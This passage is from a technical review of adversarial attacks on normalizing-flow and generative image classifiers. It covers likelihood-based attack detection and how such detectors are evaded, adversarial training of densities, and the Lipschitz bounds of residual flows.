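The flow follows the layout of ResNet-50 stage by stage, with coupling blocks in place of residual blocks. Ordinary pooling discards information, so the flow instead uses two invertible operations, a wavelet transform near the input and a discrete cosine transform at the end. The cosine transform turns each of the 3,072 final feature maps into its mean and 48 finer components. The flow keeps all of these, while a ResNet keeps only the means. The means still contribute by far the most to the flow's label, although they make up only 2% of its latent vector. The flow needs about twice the computation of a ResNet-50 and three times the parameters.

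The weight $\beta$ multiplies the classification term, so a lower $\beta$ gives a more generative model. The group used values of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, plus $\beta=0$, which trains on likelihood alone, and $\beta=\infty$, which trains on labels alone. Because the likelihood term is an average over 150,528 input values, even $\beta=1$ is far from plain likelihood training.

### The attack

The group picked 200 test images at random, gave each a random target class, and used the same pairs for every model. For an image $x$ and target $t$, the attack minimizes

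$$\lVert x_{\text{adv}}-x\rVert^2+c\,\max\Bigl(\max_{y\neq t}\ell_y-\ell_t,\;-\kappa\Bigr)+d\,\bigl(m-\log p(x_{\text{adv}})\bigr)^2$$

where $\ell_y$ is the score of class $y$ (a logit for the ResNet, $\log p(x_{\text{adv}}\mid y)$ for a flow) and $m$ is the median log-likelihood of the training images. The first two terms are the plain Carlini-Wagner attack, whose class term switches off once the target's score leads by $\kappa$. The last term pulls the likelihood towards the middle of the normal range, to get past a two-sided likelihood test.

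The scores are log-probabilities up to a shared constant, so $\kappa=0.01$ requires the target to be only 1.01 times as probable as the runner-up, and $\kappa=1$ requires it to be 2.7 times as probable. At $\kappa=\infty$ the class term always stays active, and the attack keeps accepting larger perturbations for higher confidence. The detection strength $d$ was 0 (the plain attack), 66 or 1000.

The attack used a trade-off constant $c$ of 10 throughout, the lowest value at which it always succeeded on all the models tested, and had no limit on the size of the change. The design therefore guarantees a 100% success rate, so the informative result is how much the attack had to change the images.

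### What the weight costs and buys

The table gives the results for $\kappa=0.01$. Perturbation is the mean per-pixel distance between the original and the attacked image, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Confidence is the average probability of the predicted class on attacked images. Both columns refer to the plain attack. Detection is the ROC-AUC of the two-sided likelihood test.

| Model | Accuracy | Bits/dim | Perturbation | Confidence | Detection, $d=0$ | Detection, $d=66$ | Detection, $d=1000$ |
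|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, $\beta=0$ | – | 2.59 | 0.033 | 89.9% | 99.8% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Flow, $\beta=1$ | 67.3% | 4.34 | 0.016 | 100% | 91.7% | 85.5% | 75.3% |
| Flow, $\beta=2$ | 71.7% | 6.14 | 0.014 | 100% | 77.3% | 61.7% | 36.8% |
| Flow, $\beta=4$ | 73.7% | 8.72 | 0.012 | 96.3% | 49.9% | 45.6% | 35.6% |
| Flow, $\beta=8$ | 74.6% | 12.35 | 0.009 | 72.2% | 65.0% | 61.6% | 37.6% |
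| Flow, $\beta=16$ | 75.5% | 17.43 | 0.008 | 65.1% | 72.7% | 70.2% | 50.4% |
| Flow, $\beta=32$ | 76.2% | 22.68 | 0.008 | 59.3% | 77.6% | 77.0% | 64.9% |
| Flow, $\beta=\infty$ | 76.3% | 47.01 | 0.007 | 60.9% | 56.3% | 56.4% | 53.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | – | 0.008 | 66.7% | – | – | – |

More weight on the likelihood makes the attacker move the image further. The perturbation rises steadily from 0.007 with labels alone to 0.016 at $\beta=1$, twice the ResNet's 0.008. That is roughly four brightness levels per pixel instead of two. However, accuracy on clean images is about ten percentage points lower than the ResNet's, which means 45% more errors.

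The first part of the gain comes with a smaller loss of accuracy than the rest. Lowering $\beta$ from $\infty$ to 4 reduces accuracy by 2.6 points and raises the perturbation from 0.007 to 0.012. Lowering it further to 1 reduces accuracy by another 6.4 points and raises the perturbation by only 0.004.

Attacks on the classifiers still succeed almost every time. The plain attack reached its target on all 200 images for each of the seven flows trained with labels, and adding the detection term never lowered the success rate below 98%. Mackowiak and colleagues conclude that a generative classifier does not fully prevent adversarial attacks, which understates how often the attacks succeeded.

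The density scores make it hard to credit the gain to a better model of images. From $\beta=4$ upwards, the flows score worse than 8 bits per dimension, the score for treating all brightness levels as equally likely, so they are useless as density models. Yet attacks on the flow at $\beta=4$ need about 70% more perturbation than attacks on the flow trained on labels alone. The likelihood term evidently changes the features in some way that improves robustness, but at $\beta=4$ it does so without producing a good model of images. Even at $\beta=1$, the flow scores 1.75 bits per dimension worse than the pure density model, or more than 260,000 bits over a whole image.

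The flow at $\beta=0$ needs the largest perturbation, 0.033. It was trained without labels, so nothing ties its thousand latent Gaussians to ImageNet's thousand classes, and the attack only moves an image from one arbitrary cluster to another. The least useful classifier in the study is therefore the most robust by this measure, but a large perturbation counts in a model's favour only if the model's labels are meaningful.

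### How solid the factor of two is

The trend across the flows is regular enough that it is unlikely to be chance. The exact perturbation sizes are less reliable, because the attack doesn't seem to have found the smallest perturbations that succeed.

A minimal attack at $\kappa=0.01$ should stop just across the decision boundary, where the target class barely beats the runner-up. But the flows at $\beta=1$ and $\beta=2$ assigned the target label with almost 100% confidence to the images that fooled them. Mackowiak and colleagues explain that this happens late in the attack, after the class term has switched off, when shrinking the perturbation moves the image into a region where the model is even more confident.

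Smaller successful changes must therefore exist. On the straight line from an attacked image back to the original, the target's lead falls from well above $\kappa$ to below zero. Where it equals $\kappa$, the attack still works with a smaller change. How much smaller depends on how steeply the scores change along the line. A search along each line would have found the size of the reduction, but the paper doesn't report one.

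The step size may be part of the problem. The attack represents each pixel as $\tfrac12(\tanh w+1)$, which keeps it between 0 and 1, and updates $w$ with the Adam optimizer at an initial learning rate of 0.01. Adam's first step changes each $w$ by about that much, which moves a mid-grey pixel by 0.005, more than half of the ResNet's average perturbation. Later steps can be smaller, but the attack is coarse for measuring distances of 0.007 or 0.008.

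The results are also somewhat noisy. Requiring a larger margin $\kappa$ should never reduce the perturbation needed, yet at $\kappa=1$ the average perturbation is 0.015 for $\beta=1$ and 0.011 for $\beta=4$, slightly below the values at $\kappa=0.01$. Differences of 0.001 are therefore within the error of the method. That includes the gap between the ResNet and the flow trained on labels alone, but not the gap between 0.016 and 0.008.

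The published table gives a perturbation of 0.08 for the ResNet at $\kappa=1$, which is almost certainly a misprint for 0.008. A value of 0.08 would make the ResNet five times as robust as the best flow classifier. But the value at $\kappa=0.01$ is 0.008, the value at $\kappa=\infty$ is only 0.056, and the axis of the group's plot for $\kappa=1$ ends at 0.04.

At $\kappa=\infty$ the flow at $\beta=1$ has an average perturbation of 0.180, against 0.056 for the ResNet. This threefold difference does not show that the flow is more robust, because the attack keeps raising the target's lead until the gain no longer outweighs the penalty on distance, which is farther than any attacker needs to go. Suppose the lead grows linearly, with slope $g$, as the image moves a distance $r$. The attack then minimizes $r^2-c\,g\,r$, and the best distance is $r=cg/2$. A steeper score, which is easier to exploit,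 therefore gives a larger perturbation.

Random targets also make the attack harder. Turning a dog into a harvestman spider is harder than turning it into another breed of dog, and an attacker who only wants an error can choose the easiest class. The flow at $\beta=1$ is much less certain than the ResNet about clean images, with an average predictive entropy of 1.92 against about 1.0. Its top guesses are closer in probability, so its advantage against an untargeted attack, which the group didn't run, could be smaller than a factor of two, or absent.

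Mackowiak and colleagues note that their factor of two agrees with what Li and colleagues measured for the deep Bayes classifiers on a simplified version of CIFAR-10. This agreement offers limited reassurance, since Tramèr and colleagues broke deep Bayes by finding the one term in its scores that mattered. The ImageNet flows have not faced an attack designed around their weak points. They were tested only with one family of gradient attacks, at one value of $c$, on 200 images. Carlini and Wagner's original attack searches for a suitable $c$ for each image, which matters here because the models' scores differ in steepness, so the same $c$ does not suit them all equally.

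### Confident when wrong

On clean images, the most generative classifier ($\beta=1$) is the least overconfident. Errors should make up no more than 0.3% of predictions with at least 99.7% confidence. The actual error rate is 3.9 times that limit at $\beta=1$, 5.1 times at $\beta=\infty$, and 6.8 times for the ResNet.

Under attack the order reverses, and the ResNet's wrong answers have an average confidence of 67%, compared with practically 100% for the flows at $\beta=1$ and $\beta=2$. Mackowiak and colleagues concede that generative classifiers seem more vulnerable in this respect.

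If the flow is uncertain on clean images but confident on attacked ones, a defender might try to treat unusually high confidence as a sign of attack. But less confident adversarial images must exist between the attacked image and the original, so an attacker who knew about the rule could stop earlier.

### Detection under attack

The flow at $\beta=1$ detects the plain attack with an ROC-AUC of 91.7%. Adding the detection term to the attack lowers this to 85.5% at $d=66$ and 75.3% at $d=1000$, but the average perturbation nearly doubles, from 0.016 to 0.031. To fool the classifier and partly hide from the detector, the attacker has to change the image about four times as much as in a plain attack on the ResNet, which is the best result for generative classifiers in the study.

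At $\beta=2$ the detector's score falls from 77.3% to 36.8%, so the attacked images look *more* typical than clean ones, while the perturbation rises only from 0.014 to 0.019. This happens because the detection term pulls every image towards the median, where few real images lie exactly. An attack that reached the median every time would bring the score to 0%. Spreading the images over the normal range would be enough to evade detection, because the score would then be 50% and the test could not tell attacked images from clean ones.

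The detector would also catch fewer attacks in use than its ROC-AUC suggests. Mackowiak and colleagues don't report how many it catches at a practical setting, such as one false alarm per thousand clean images. As a rough guide, if the suspicion scores of clean and attacked images followed normal distributions of equal width, a detector with an ROC-AUC of 91.7% would catch about 13% of attacks at that false-alarm rate, and one with 75.3% would catch about 2%.

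There is little reason to think 75.3% is the lowest possible score. The score was still falling at the highest strength the group tried, and the attack relied on gradients and one fixed set of weights. On CIFAR-10, a boundary attack did far better than a gradient attack of this kind, but nobody has reported a boundary attack on the ImageNet flows.

Detection also does not improve steadily as the likelihood gets more weight. The score against the plain attack falls from 77.6% at $\beta=32$ to 49.9% at $\beta=4$, then climbs to 91.7% at $\beta=1$. The flow at $\beta=32$ detects the plain attack as well as the flow at $\beta=2$, despite a very poor density score of 22.68 bits per dimension. At $\beta=4$ the attack leaves no trace in the likelihood, even though it is not designed to evade detection. The paper does not explain the dip. Anyone who tuned $\beta$ for accuracy and perturbation alone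 might well choose 4, where the plain attack is hardest to detect.

High-confidence attacks are easier to detect. At $\kappa=\infty$ the detector scores above 97% for almost every flow and detection strength, except at $\beta=16$, where it scores between 60% and 73% for unexplained reasons. The high scores come from the geometry of the latent space. The target's lead over another class is half the difference between two squared distances, which grows without limit as $z$ moves away from the other class's centre and past the target's own. Maximising confidence therefore moves $z$ far outside the region that real images occupy and into an area of low density. But the attacker gains nothing from the extra confidence, because the generative flows already assign almost all probability to the wrong class at $\kappa=0.01$.

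### How the attack hides

The group saw that the detection-aware attack had lowered contrast evenly across each image. Flows tend to give low-contrast images a high likelihood, while noise-like perturbations lower it. The attack combines the two effects so that the overall likelihood is about average.

Small uniform changes to an image can add up to a large change in its likelihood because they are spread over 150,528 values. For example, reducing contrast by 5% changes a typical pixel by around 0.01, which few people would notice. If it also shortened the latent vector by 5%, the Gaussian term would rise by about 10,000 bits, or 0.07 bits per dimension.

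The two-sided test detects reduced contrast or added noise well when only one is present. The flow at $\beta=1$ reaches an ROC-AUC of 97.0% on unattacked images with artificially reduced contrast and 95.3% on images with Gaussian noise. The test fails on the combination because it uses a single number, in which the two abnormalities can cancel and give the image an ordinary score. A detector that measured contrast and noise separately might do better, though perhaps only until an attacker included both measurements in the attack loss.

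### Ordinary corruption

Modelling the whole image did not make the flows more robust than the ResNet to non-adversarial corruption such as blur, fog or compression. The group tested this with a standard benchmark that applies 15 kinds of corruption at five severities and combines the error rates into a score, where lower is better. The ResNet scores 78.2, while the flows range from 83.1 at $\beta=32$ to 98.5 at $\beta=1$, so the most generative classifier is the worst. Its lower accuracy on clean images explains part of the gap, but the ResNet also does better on a relative score that measures only how much performance deteriorates under corruption, at 109 against 113 to 119 for the flows.

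The generative models can detect some of the corruption. Averaged over all the corruptions, the likelihood test has an ROC-AUC of 67.9% at $\beta=1$ and 73.6% at $\beta=2$, compared with 44.2% for the flow trained on labels alone. The results vary widely by corruption. At $\beta=1$ the test detects noise, fog and reduced contrast very well, but scores only 33.0% on snow and 43.5% on changes in brightness.

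On this evidence, Mackowiak and colleagues call $\beta=2$ the most robust classifier, since it detects many corruptions and its accuracy is less than six points below the ResNet's. But its detector falls to 36.8% under attack, so the best weight for detecting accidental corruption can be a bad choice for detecting adversarial attacks.

The group measured how strongly features at the centre of the image respond to each input pixel, and the results suggest why the likelihood term didn't improve generalization. At $\beta=4$ and below, the response is concentrated in a patch about 64 pixels wide, out of 224. That is only about twice the width of the 32-pixel block behind each position in the flow's final 7-by-7 grid. At higher $\beta$, the response spreads out and resembles that of a ResNet. A heavier likelihood term (lower $\beta$) seems to make the network rely more on local detail, which is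 nearly the opposite of the early hope that a generative model would use features such as four legs and pointed ears.

### Later weight sweeps

No one seems to have replicated the ImageNet study or tested its flows with a stronger suite of attacks. Researchers have examined related models more closely, and their results are a reason to be cautious about small gains measured with one attack.

*A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021) is the nearest case. It re-examined ordinary classifiers trained with an information bottleneck, the principle from which Ardizzone and colleagues derived the loss for flows. Earlier papers had reported that such classifiers could match or beat adversarial training. On MNIST, the group varied the bottleneck weight and found large gains under a single-step gradient attack, even when the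 attack could change each pixel by half the brightness range. Gains at that budget should have raised suspicion, because an attacker can use it to turn every image a uniform grey. A multi-step attack with a smaller budget and many random restarts reduced accuracy to zero.

On CIFAR-10, Korshunova and colleagues combined parts of AutoAttack with another strong attack. Models without the bottleneck had no robust accuracy left. Results for models with it varied widely between training runs, and the one they call their highest-scoring model kept 15.8%. The loss surface around that model's test images was unusually flat, which misleads gradient attacks. They conclude that the bottleneck alone is not a strong defence but leave open whether it helps a little. Unlike flows, these networks can discard information, so the result doesn't transfer directly. But it does show how much of an apparent benefit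 from the weight can come from the attack's difficulty in finding adversarial examples.

*Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning* (2024) reports the same pattern on ImageNet with an ordinary pretrained network. Its bottleneck losses lower accuracy on clean images but improve robustness to a single-step attack and a Carlini-Wagner attack. The Carlini-Wagner attack was run on only 1% of the validation set because it requires so much computation. Neither attack would have exposed the problem that Korshunova and colleagues found.

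In the most careful recent sweep, *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained eleven joint energy-based models, which derive both a label and an unnormalized density from the scores of one network. They varied the share of the generative term from 0 to 1 while keeping architecture and data fixed. Models with an intermediate share came closest to human vision on all six comparisons. Heavier generative training also made the ImageNet models rely more on shape and less on texture, contrary to what the narrow receptive fields of the flows would suggest. One possible reason is that these models worked on the compressed output of a pretrained autoencoder, which had already removed much of the pixel-level detail that dominates a flow's likelihood. None of the six comparisons is an adversarial attack, so the sweep doesn't show whether more weight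 on the likelihood improves robustness.

Others have added a generative term to adversarial training. In the ablation from *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025), the term for $\log p(x)$ improved classification and image generation. All the variants were trained on attacked images, so the ablation doesn't show how the likelihood would affect robustness without adversarial training.

The current standard measure of robustness on ImageNet is accuracy under AutoAttack with each pixel value changed by at most 4/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses it to select models from the RobustBench leaderboard. That limit is 0.0157 of the brightness range, almost exactly the average change that moved images into a randomly chosen class at $\beta=1$. Since causing any error is easier than causing a particular one, even the most generative of these classifiers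 would probably have little accuracy left under that test. Mackowiak and colleagues have released their trained models, so anyone could run it.

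## Whether the likelihood score can be trusted under attack

A classifier can reliably reject unlikely inputs only if its likelihood score is sound. The detection-aware attacks on Glow and the ImageNet flows tried to produce a wrong label despite the likelihood check. Pope and Balaji ignore labels and attack the score itself. One of their attacks makes a real image look unlikely, so a classifier with a rejection threshold would refuse it. The other makes an out-of-distribution input look likely, so the classifier would accept it.

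### The worst perturbation for a linear flow

Pope and Balaji begin with a case they can solve exactly. The data follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and the flow is linear. Maximum likelihood then gives $f(x)=\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu)$, up to a rotation. The Jacobian is the same everywhere, so a perturbation $\delta$ affects only the Gaussian term:

$$\log p(x+\delta)=-\tfrac12(x+\delta-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x+\delta-\mu)+\text{constant}$$

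The attacker wants to make this as low as possible with a $\delta$ of $L_2$ length at most $\varepsilon$. Let $u_i$ be the principal directions of the data and $\lambda_i$ the variances along them. In these directions the input has coordinates $a_i=u_i^{\top}(x-\mu)$ and the perturbation has coordinates $d_i=u_i^{\top}\delta$. The problem becomes

$$\max_d\;\sum_i\frac{(a_i+d_i)^2}{\lambda_i}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i d_i^2=\varepsilon^2$$

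With a Lagrange multiplier $\eta$ for the budget, the solution satisfies $(a_i+d_i)/\lambda_i=\eta d_i$, which gives

$$d_i=\frac{a_i}{\eta\lambda_i-1}$$

The multiplier is at least $1/\lambda_{\min}$ and is set so that the perturbation uses the whole budget. The denominator is smallest where the variance is smallest, so that direction usually gets most of the perturbation. (The paper's main text misprints the coordinate vector in this formula. The appendix correctly gives $U^{\top}(\mu-x)$, which is $-a$.) For an input at the mean, the perturbation $\varepsilon u_{\min}$ lowers the log-likelihood most, by $\varepsilon^2/(2\lambda_{\min})$.

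Directions of small variance are vulnerable because the flow stretches them the most. To turn the data into a standard Gaussian, it multiplies direction $i$, which has variance $\lambda_i$, by $1/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, and this magnifies an attacker's change along that direction by the same factor. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, so the directions of small variance are fine, noise-like patterns, which people barely notice when they are faint.

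For a two-dimensional Gaussian with independent coordinates, mean zero and variances 1 and 0.01, the log-likelihood is $-\tfrac12(x_1^2+100x_2^2)+0.46$. The point $(1,\,0.1)$ is one standard deviation from the mean in each direction. Among perturbations of this point with Euclidean norm at most 0.3, the one that reduces the log-likelihood most is about $(0.008,\,0.300)$, almost entirely in the low-variance direction. It reduces the log-likelihood by 7.5 nats, while a perturbation of the same size in the high-variance direction reduces it by 0.35 nats.

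A threshold set to reject the least likely 1% of clean inputs rejects any input with $x_1^2+100x_2^2$ above 9.21. The table shows how far an attacker has to move an input, along one direction at a time, to change the decision.

| Goal | Starting point | Narrow direction | Wide direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get a valid input rejected | One standard deviation out in both | 0.19 | 1.87 |
| Get an invalid input accepted | Ten standard deviations out in the direction used | 0.70 | 6.97 |

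Both attacks need a perturbation only one tenth as large in the narrow direction. Because a flow is sensitive enough to detect small irregularities, an attacker can create or remove one with a small change to the input.

An attacker can lower the likelihood without seeing the input. Pope and Balaji also derive the best universal perturbation, a single $\delta$ added to every input. The terms that depend on the individual input cancel when averaged over the data, so the best $\delta$ is again $\varepsilon u_{\min}$. In the example, this fixed shift lowers the log-likelihood by 4.5 nats on average, compared with about 6.9 for perturbations tailored to each input.

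### Attacks on deep flows

A deep flow has no such formula, so an attacker follows the gradient of its log-likelihood. Pope and Balaji ran the likelihood-lowering attack on Glow models of CIFAR-10 and LSUN (scene photographs) and on RealNVP models of LSUN and CelebA (celebrity faces). They found the flows extremely sensitive to it. They also warn that the scores become unstable at budgets of 8 or more on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, which makes the most extreme scores less reliable.

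A small change to an image might be enough to cause a false rejection. Fetaya and colleagues' reweighted Glow gives CIFAR-10 photographs an average of 3.54 bits per dimension and rejects anything above 4. Its average stretch factor is about 90. By a rough calculation, a perturbation stretched that much and pointing directly away from the latent origin would reach the threshold at about 0.8 of a brightness level per pixel. An attacker who finds directions with more stretch would need a smaller change.

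*Multi-Scale Architectures Matter* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from lossless image compression with flows, where a less likely image takes up more storage. An almost invisible perturbation in this example reduces the compression ratio from 2.5 to 1. For 8-bit images, this is a rise from 3.2 to 8 bits per dimension, the size of the uncompressed file.

Xia and colleagues trace the weakness to a design choice that Glow and RealNVP share for efficiency. Between stages, these flows split off some of the latent variables and score them with a Gaussian whose mean and standard deviation a network predicts from the remaining variables. Xia and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much a perturbation can change this score. The bound grows with the fifth power of a constant that limits, among other things, the inverse of the predicted standard deviation. An upper bound doesn't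 prove that a layer is vulnerable, but the dependence on the standard deviation matches the linear case, where a narrow Gaussian magnifies small errors. Removing the splits worsens a Glow with shift-only coupling layers from 3.42 to 4.38 bits per dimension.

The group also found that ordinary projected gradient descent gets stuck when it attacks the combined likelihood. Their stronger attack weights each stage's score separately. A flow that seems to withstand the ordinary attack may therefore still be vulnerable.

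The opposite attack raises the likelihood of out-of-distribution inputs. Pope and Balaji report it only for Glow, starting from uniform random noise. No density model can give such noise an average score below 8 bits per dimension, because the noise can't be compressed. In their example, the attacked noise scores 4.2, which Fetaya and colleagues' CIFAR-10 threshold of 4 would only just reject. A two-sided test would not help much, because the attacker can stop as soon as the score enters the normal range.

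Behrmann and colleagues argue that the likelihoods Glow assigns to noise images are not meaningful, because the change-of-variables formula assumes an inverse and Glow cannot numerically invert these images. They also searched within the faint uniform noise that practitioners add to training images, and found inputs there that a Glow model reconstructs badly. An attacker might therefore be able to make the score unreliable by changing a real image only slightly, and the threshold rule would still compare that score with its cut-off as usual.

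In *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, Cao, Lin and Chen (2024) attacked factory inspection detectors, which learn what undamaged products look like and flag the rest. Two of the detectors, CFlow and FastFlow, fit a flow to features from a pretrained network. The attack lowered the anomaly scores of defective toothbrushes and raised those of good ones, changing each pixel by at most 2/255. CFlow's ROC-AUC dropped from 85.3% to 0 and FastFlow's from 94.7% to 0. An ROC-AUC of 0 means that every defective toothbrush was scored as more normal than every good one. The three detectors without flows also fell to 0, so the result doesn't show that flows are especially vulnerable. The pretrained features may be partly responsible.

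### Training the likelihood on attacked images

Adversarial training is the standard defence for classifiers, and it carries over to densities. At each step, an inner attack looks for the perturbation that most lowers the likelihood, and training then raises the likelihood of the perturbed image:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_x\Bigl[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}-\log p_\theta(x+\delta)\Bigr]$$

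Pope and Balaji use the linear flow to study the resulting trade-off between robustness and accuracy on clean data. The narrow direction of the example, taken by itself, shows where the trade-off comes from. The attack always pushes a point away from the mean, from $a$ to a distance of $|a|+\varepsilon$. A Gaussian trained on the attacked points therefore learns the variance

$$\mathbb E\bigl(|a|+\varepsilon\bigr)^2=\lambda+2\varepsilon\sqrt{2\lambda/\pi}+\varepsilon^2$$

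With $\lambda=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.3$, the model's variance is 0.148, almost fifteen times the true variance. The model becomes less sensitive by spreading probability over regions without clean data, which lowers the density it assigns to the clean data.

Pope and Balaji propose a compromise called hybrid adversarial training, which trains on a mixture of clean and perturbed inputs. The name has nothing to do with hybrid models, and no labels are involved. This table compares the three kinds of training in the narrow direction, with losses in nats above the ordinary model's loss on clean data:

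| Training data | Learned standard deviation | Extra loss, clean | Extra loss, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.10 | 0 | 6.89 |
| Attacked | 0.38 | 0.88 | 1.35 |
| Half of each | 0.28 | 0.60 | 1.47 |

The mixture recovers about a third of the likelihood lost on clean data and loses little of the protection. Pope and Balaji report that hybrid adversarial training significantly improved the robustness of the deep flows.

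According to Pope and Balaji, adversarial training fails against universal perturbations, and the linear flow suggests why. If training shifts every input by the same $\delta$, the model can fit the shifted data by moving its mean by $\delta$ and leaving its variances unchanged. An attacker can then use $-\delta$. In the example, the mean of the attacked inputs would be 0.6 from the model's mean, and this mismatch would lower the average log-likelihood by 18 nats instead of the original 4.5.

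Xia and colleagues get a better compromise by constraining the vulnerable layers directly. This raised their flow's compression ratio under a ten-step gradient attack from 1.04 to 1.40 (from 7.7 to 5.7 bits per dimension). They report almost no loss on clean images and slightly more robustness than with adversarial training. But attacked images still take up far more space than clean ones, which the flow compresses by a factor of about 2.5 in their example.

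Making the likelihood more stable also makes a rejection rule based on it less sensitive to abnormal inputs. Suppose the two-dimensional model widens its narrow direction to a variance of 0.148 and keeps the other at 1, and the threshold again rejects 1% of clean inputs. If an input is at the mean in the wide direction, the original model rejects it once it is 0.30 from the mean in the narrow direction, or three standard deviations of the real data. The widened model rejects it only at a distance of about 1.0, or ten standard deviations. The widened model refuses fewer valid inputs under attack, but it also accepts many inputs that the original would have rejected. The detectors on Glow classifiers caught some attacks because small irregularities lowered the likelihood so much, and adversarial training of the likelihood reduces that effect.

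Measurements on energy-based models point the same way. These models assign each input an energy, which is its negative log-density without the normalizing constant. *Your Classifier Can Do More* reports that attacks on CIFAR-10 images changed the energy by an average of 10.18 for an ordinary classifier, but only 1.46 after standard adversarial training. This isn't a clean test of a detector, because the energies seem to be those of the image together with its label. Still, a smaller gap between clean and attacked inputs makes them harder to separate with a threshold.

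### Adversarial training with labels

The natural next step would be to train a flow classifier with both the likelihood and classification terms computed on attacked images, but no one appears to have published such an experiment. *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares hybrid models on CIFAR-10. It lists Glow at 67.6% accuracy and a residual flow at 70.3%, but leaves the robust accuracy column blank for both.

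One version of *FlowPure* trains its flow on attacked images, but only to clean them. Cleaning is also risky before a rejection rule, because it can remove the reason for rejecting an input. When Cao and colleagues placed a diffusion-based cleaner before one of their inspection systems, weak cleaning left the system open to attack and strong cleaning erased the defects. At the best setting they tried, the ROC-AUC under attack was 50.6%, about the same as guessing.

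The closest match to an adversarially trained flow classifier is the model in Yin (2022), in *Generative Robust Classification*. It uses ten networks, one for each CIFAR-10 class. Network $k$ learns to give high scores to images of its class and low scores to images from the other nine, even after an attacker has altered those images to raise the score. Yin treats the score $d_k(x)$ as an unnormalized log-density,

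$$p(x\mid k)=\frac{e^{d_k(x)}}{Z_k}$$

A flow's normalizing constant is known, but here $Z_k$ is unknown, so Yin learns a correction $c_k$ for each class and predicts the class with the highest $d_k(x)+c_k$. The corrections were tiny and raised test accuracy only from 88.12% to 88.15%.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy ($L_2$ budget 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Yin's generative classifier | 88.12% | 72.27% |
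| Adversarially trained softmax classifier | 90.83% | 70.17% |

The budget is almost four times the 0.13 at which attacks broke the Glow classifiers. The generative model's advantage grows with larger perturbations, even though its training used a budget of 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the softmax model. Yin conjectures that modelling each class leads to more meaningful features. This suggests that a generative design can compete once training includes attacks, but its lead of about two points comes with a similar loss of clean accuracy.

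Yin's evaluation was reasonably careful. Tramèr and colleagues had shown that attacking the cross-entropy loss is a poor way to test this kind of classifier, so Yin used their alternative, which raises each wrong class's score separately and keeps the most successful result. But the paper reports no AutoAttack results, and it used the test set to decide when to stop training. The design also needs a separate network for every class, which makes it impractical for ImageNet's thousand classes. An earlier classifier of this type was ten times as large as a robust softmax model and did much worse.

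Recent models avoid that problem by reading all the class scores from one network. Yin and colleagues train the classification term on attacked images. For the generative term, they train the network to distinguish real images from out-of-distribution images that an attack has altered to look real. On CIFAR-10, the model reaches 91.92% clean accuracy and 75.75% under AutoAttack at an $L_2$ budget of 0.5. Standard adversarial training without the generative term reaches 92.43% and 75.73%, so the generative term does not measurably improve robustness there, although it greatly improves the generated images. Further gains in image quality lower robust accuracy to 74.65%.

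On ImageNet, the group's largest model reaches 56.40% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 33.38% for the adversarially trained network it started from. That network was trained against $L_\infty$ attacks but tested with $L_2$ attacks, so the gap is little evidence of the generative term's effect. A ResNet-50 has a robust accuracy of 39.96% with or without the generative term.

*Your Classifier Can Do More* finds a small benefit from modelling the density of attacked images in addition to training on their labels. Its best model has 90.39% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 66.30% under AutoAttack at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. (The paper's introduction gives 68.76% for AutoAttack, but its results table lists that figure under a weaker attack, projected gradient descent with 20 steps.) In an ablation on a slightly weaker version, adversarial training with labels alone gave 62.96% before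 training collapsed at epoch 41. Adding the density of attacked images prevented the collapse and raised the result to 64.69%. Also adding the density of clean images left it at 64.61%. The tests used AutoAttack without adapting it to the model.

These results suggest that most of the robustness comes from training the model to label attacked images correctly, which doesn't require a density. The scores are also a poor substitute for a flow's likelihood. Yin, Li and Rohde show in *Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training* that this kind of training learns the support of the data, the region where data occur, but not how probable each point in it is. Knowing the support could be enough for a rejection rule, which only has to recognize inputs outside it, but they report that their model is generally worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs than RATIO, a classifier with no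 generative term. RATIO is trained directly to give low-confidence predictions on attacked out-of-distribution images, and its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 76.25%, slightly higher than theirs.

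## Whether the Lipschitz bound of a residual flow protects its classifier

A flow is easy to attack where it stretches a small change in the input into a large change in the latent vector. The affine coupling layers of Glow and RealNVP have no global limit on this stretching. Every block of a residual flow has one, because the block's invertibility depends on it. Such limits are also a standard way to prove that small input changes cannot alter a label, so a residual flow might be somewhat robust without an added defense. *Invertible Residual Networks* (Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues, 2018) calls this benefit plausible but does not test it.

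### Inverting a residual block

A residual block computes $y=x+g(x)$, where $g$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $k<1$. If two inputs are a distance $d$ apart, their values of $g$ differ by at most $kd$. The block's outputs are therefore between $(1-k)d$ and $(1+k)d$ apart, so two different inputs never give the same output.

There is no formula for the inverse, but a simple iteration finds it. Start with the guess $x_0=y$ and repeat

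$$x_{i+1}=y-g(x_i)$$

Each step multiplies the error by at most $k$. With $g(x)=0.5x$ and $y=3$, the guesses are 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.875 and so on, approaching the correct answer, 2.

To keep $k$ below 1, Behrmann and colleagues build $g$ from three convolutions and activation functions whose slope never exceeds 1. During training they rescale any convolution that could stretch its input by more than a chosen limit $c<1$, which makes $k$ at most $c^3$. On CIFAR-10, 5 to 20 iterations recovered images with no visible error, but the same procedure failed completely on a ResNet of the same design without the limit.

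The log-determinant is harder to compute than in a coupling flow, because the Jacobian of $g$, written $J_g$, has no triangular structure. Since $g$ is a contraction, a power series converges to the answer:

$$\log|\det(I+J_g)|=\operatorname{tr}(J_g)-\frac{\operatorname{tr}(J_g^2)}{2}+\frac{\operatorname{tr}(J_g^3)}{3}-\dots$$

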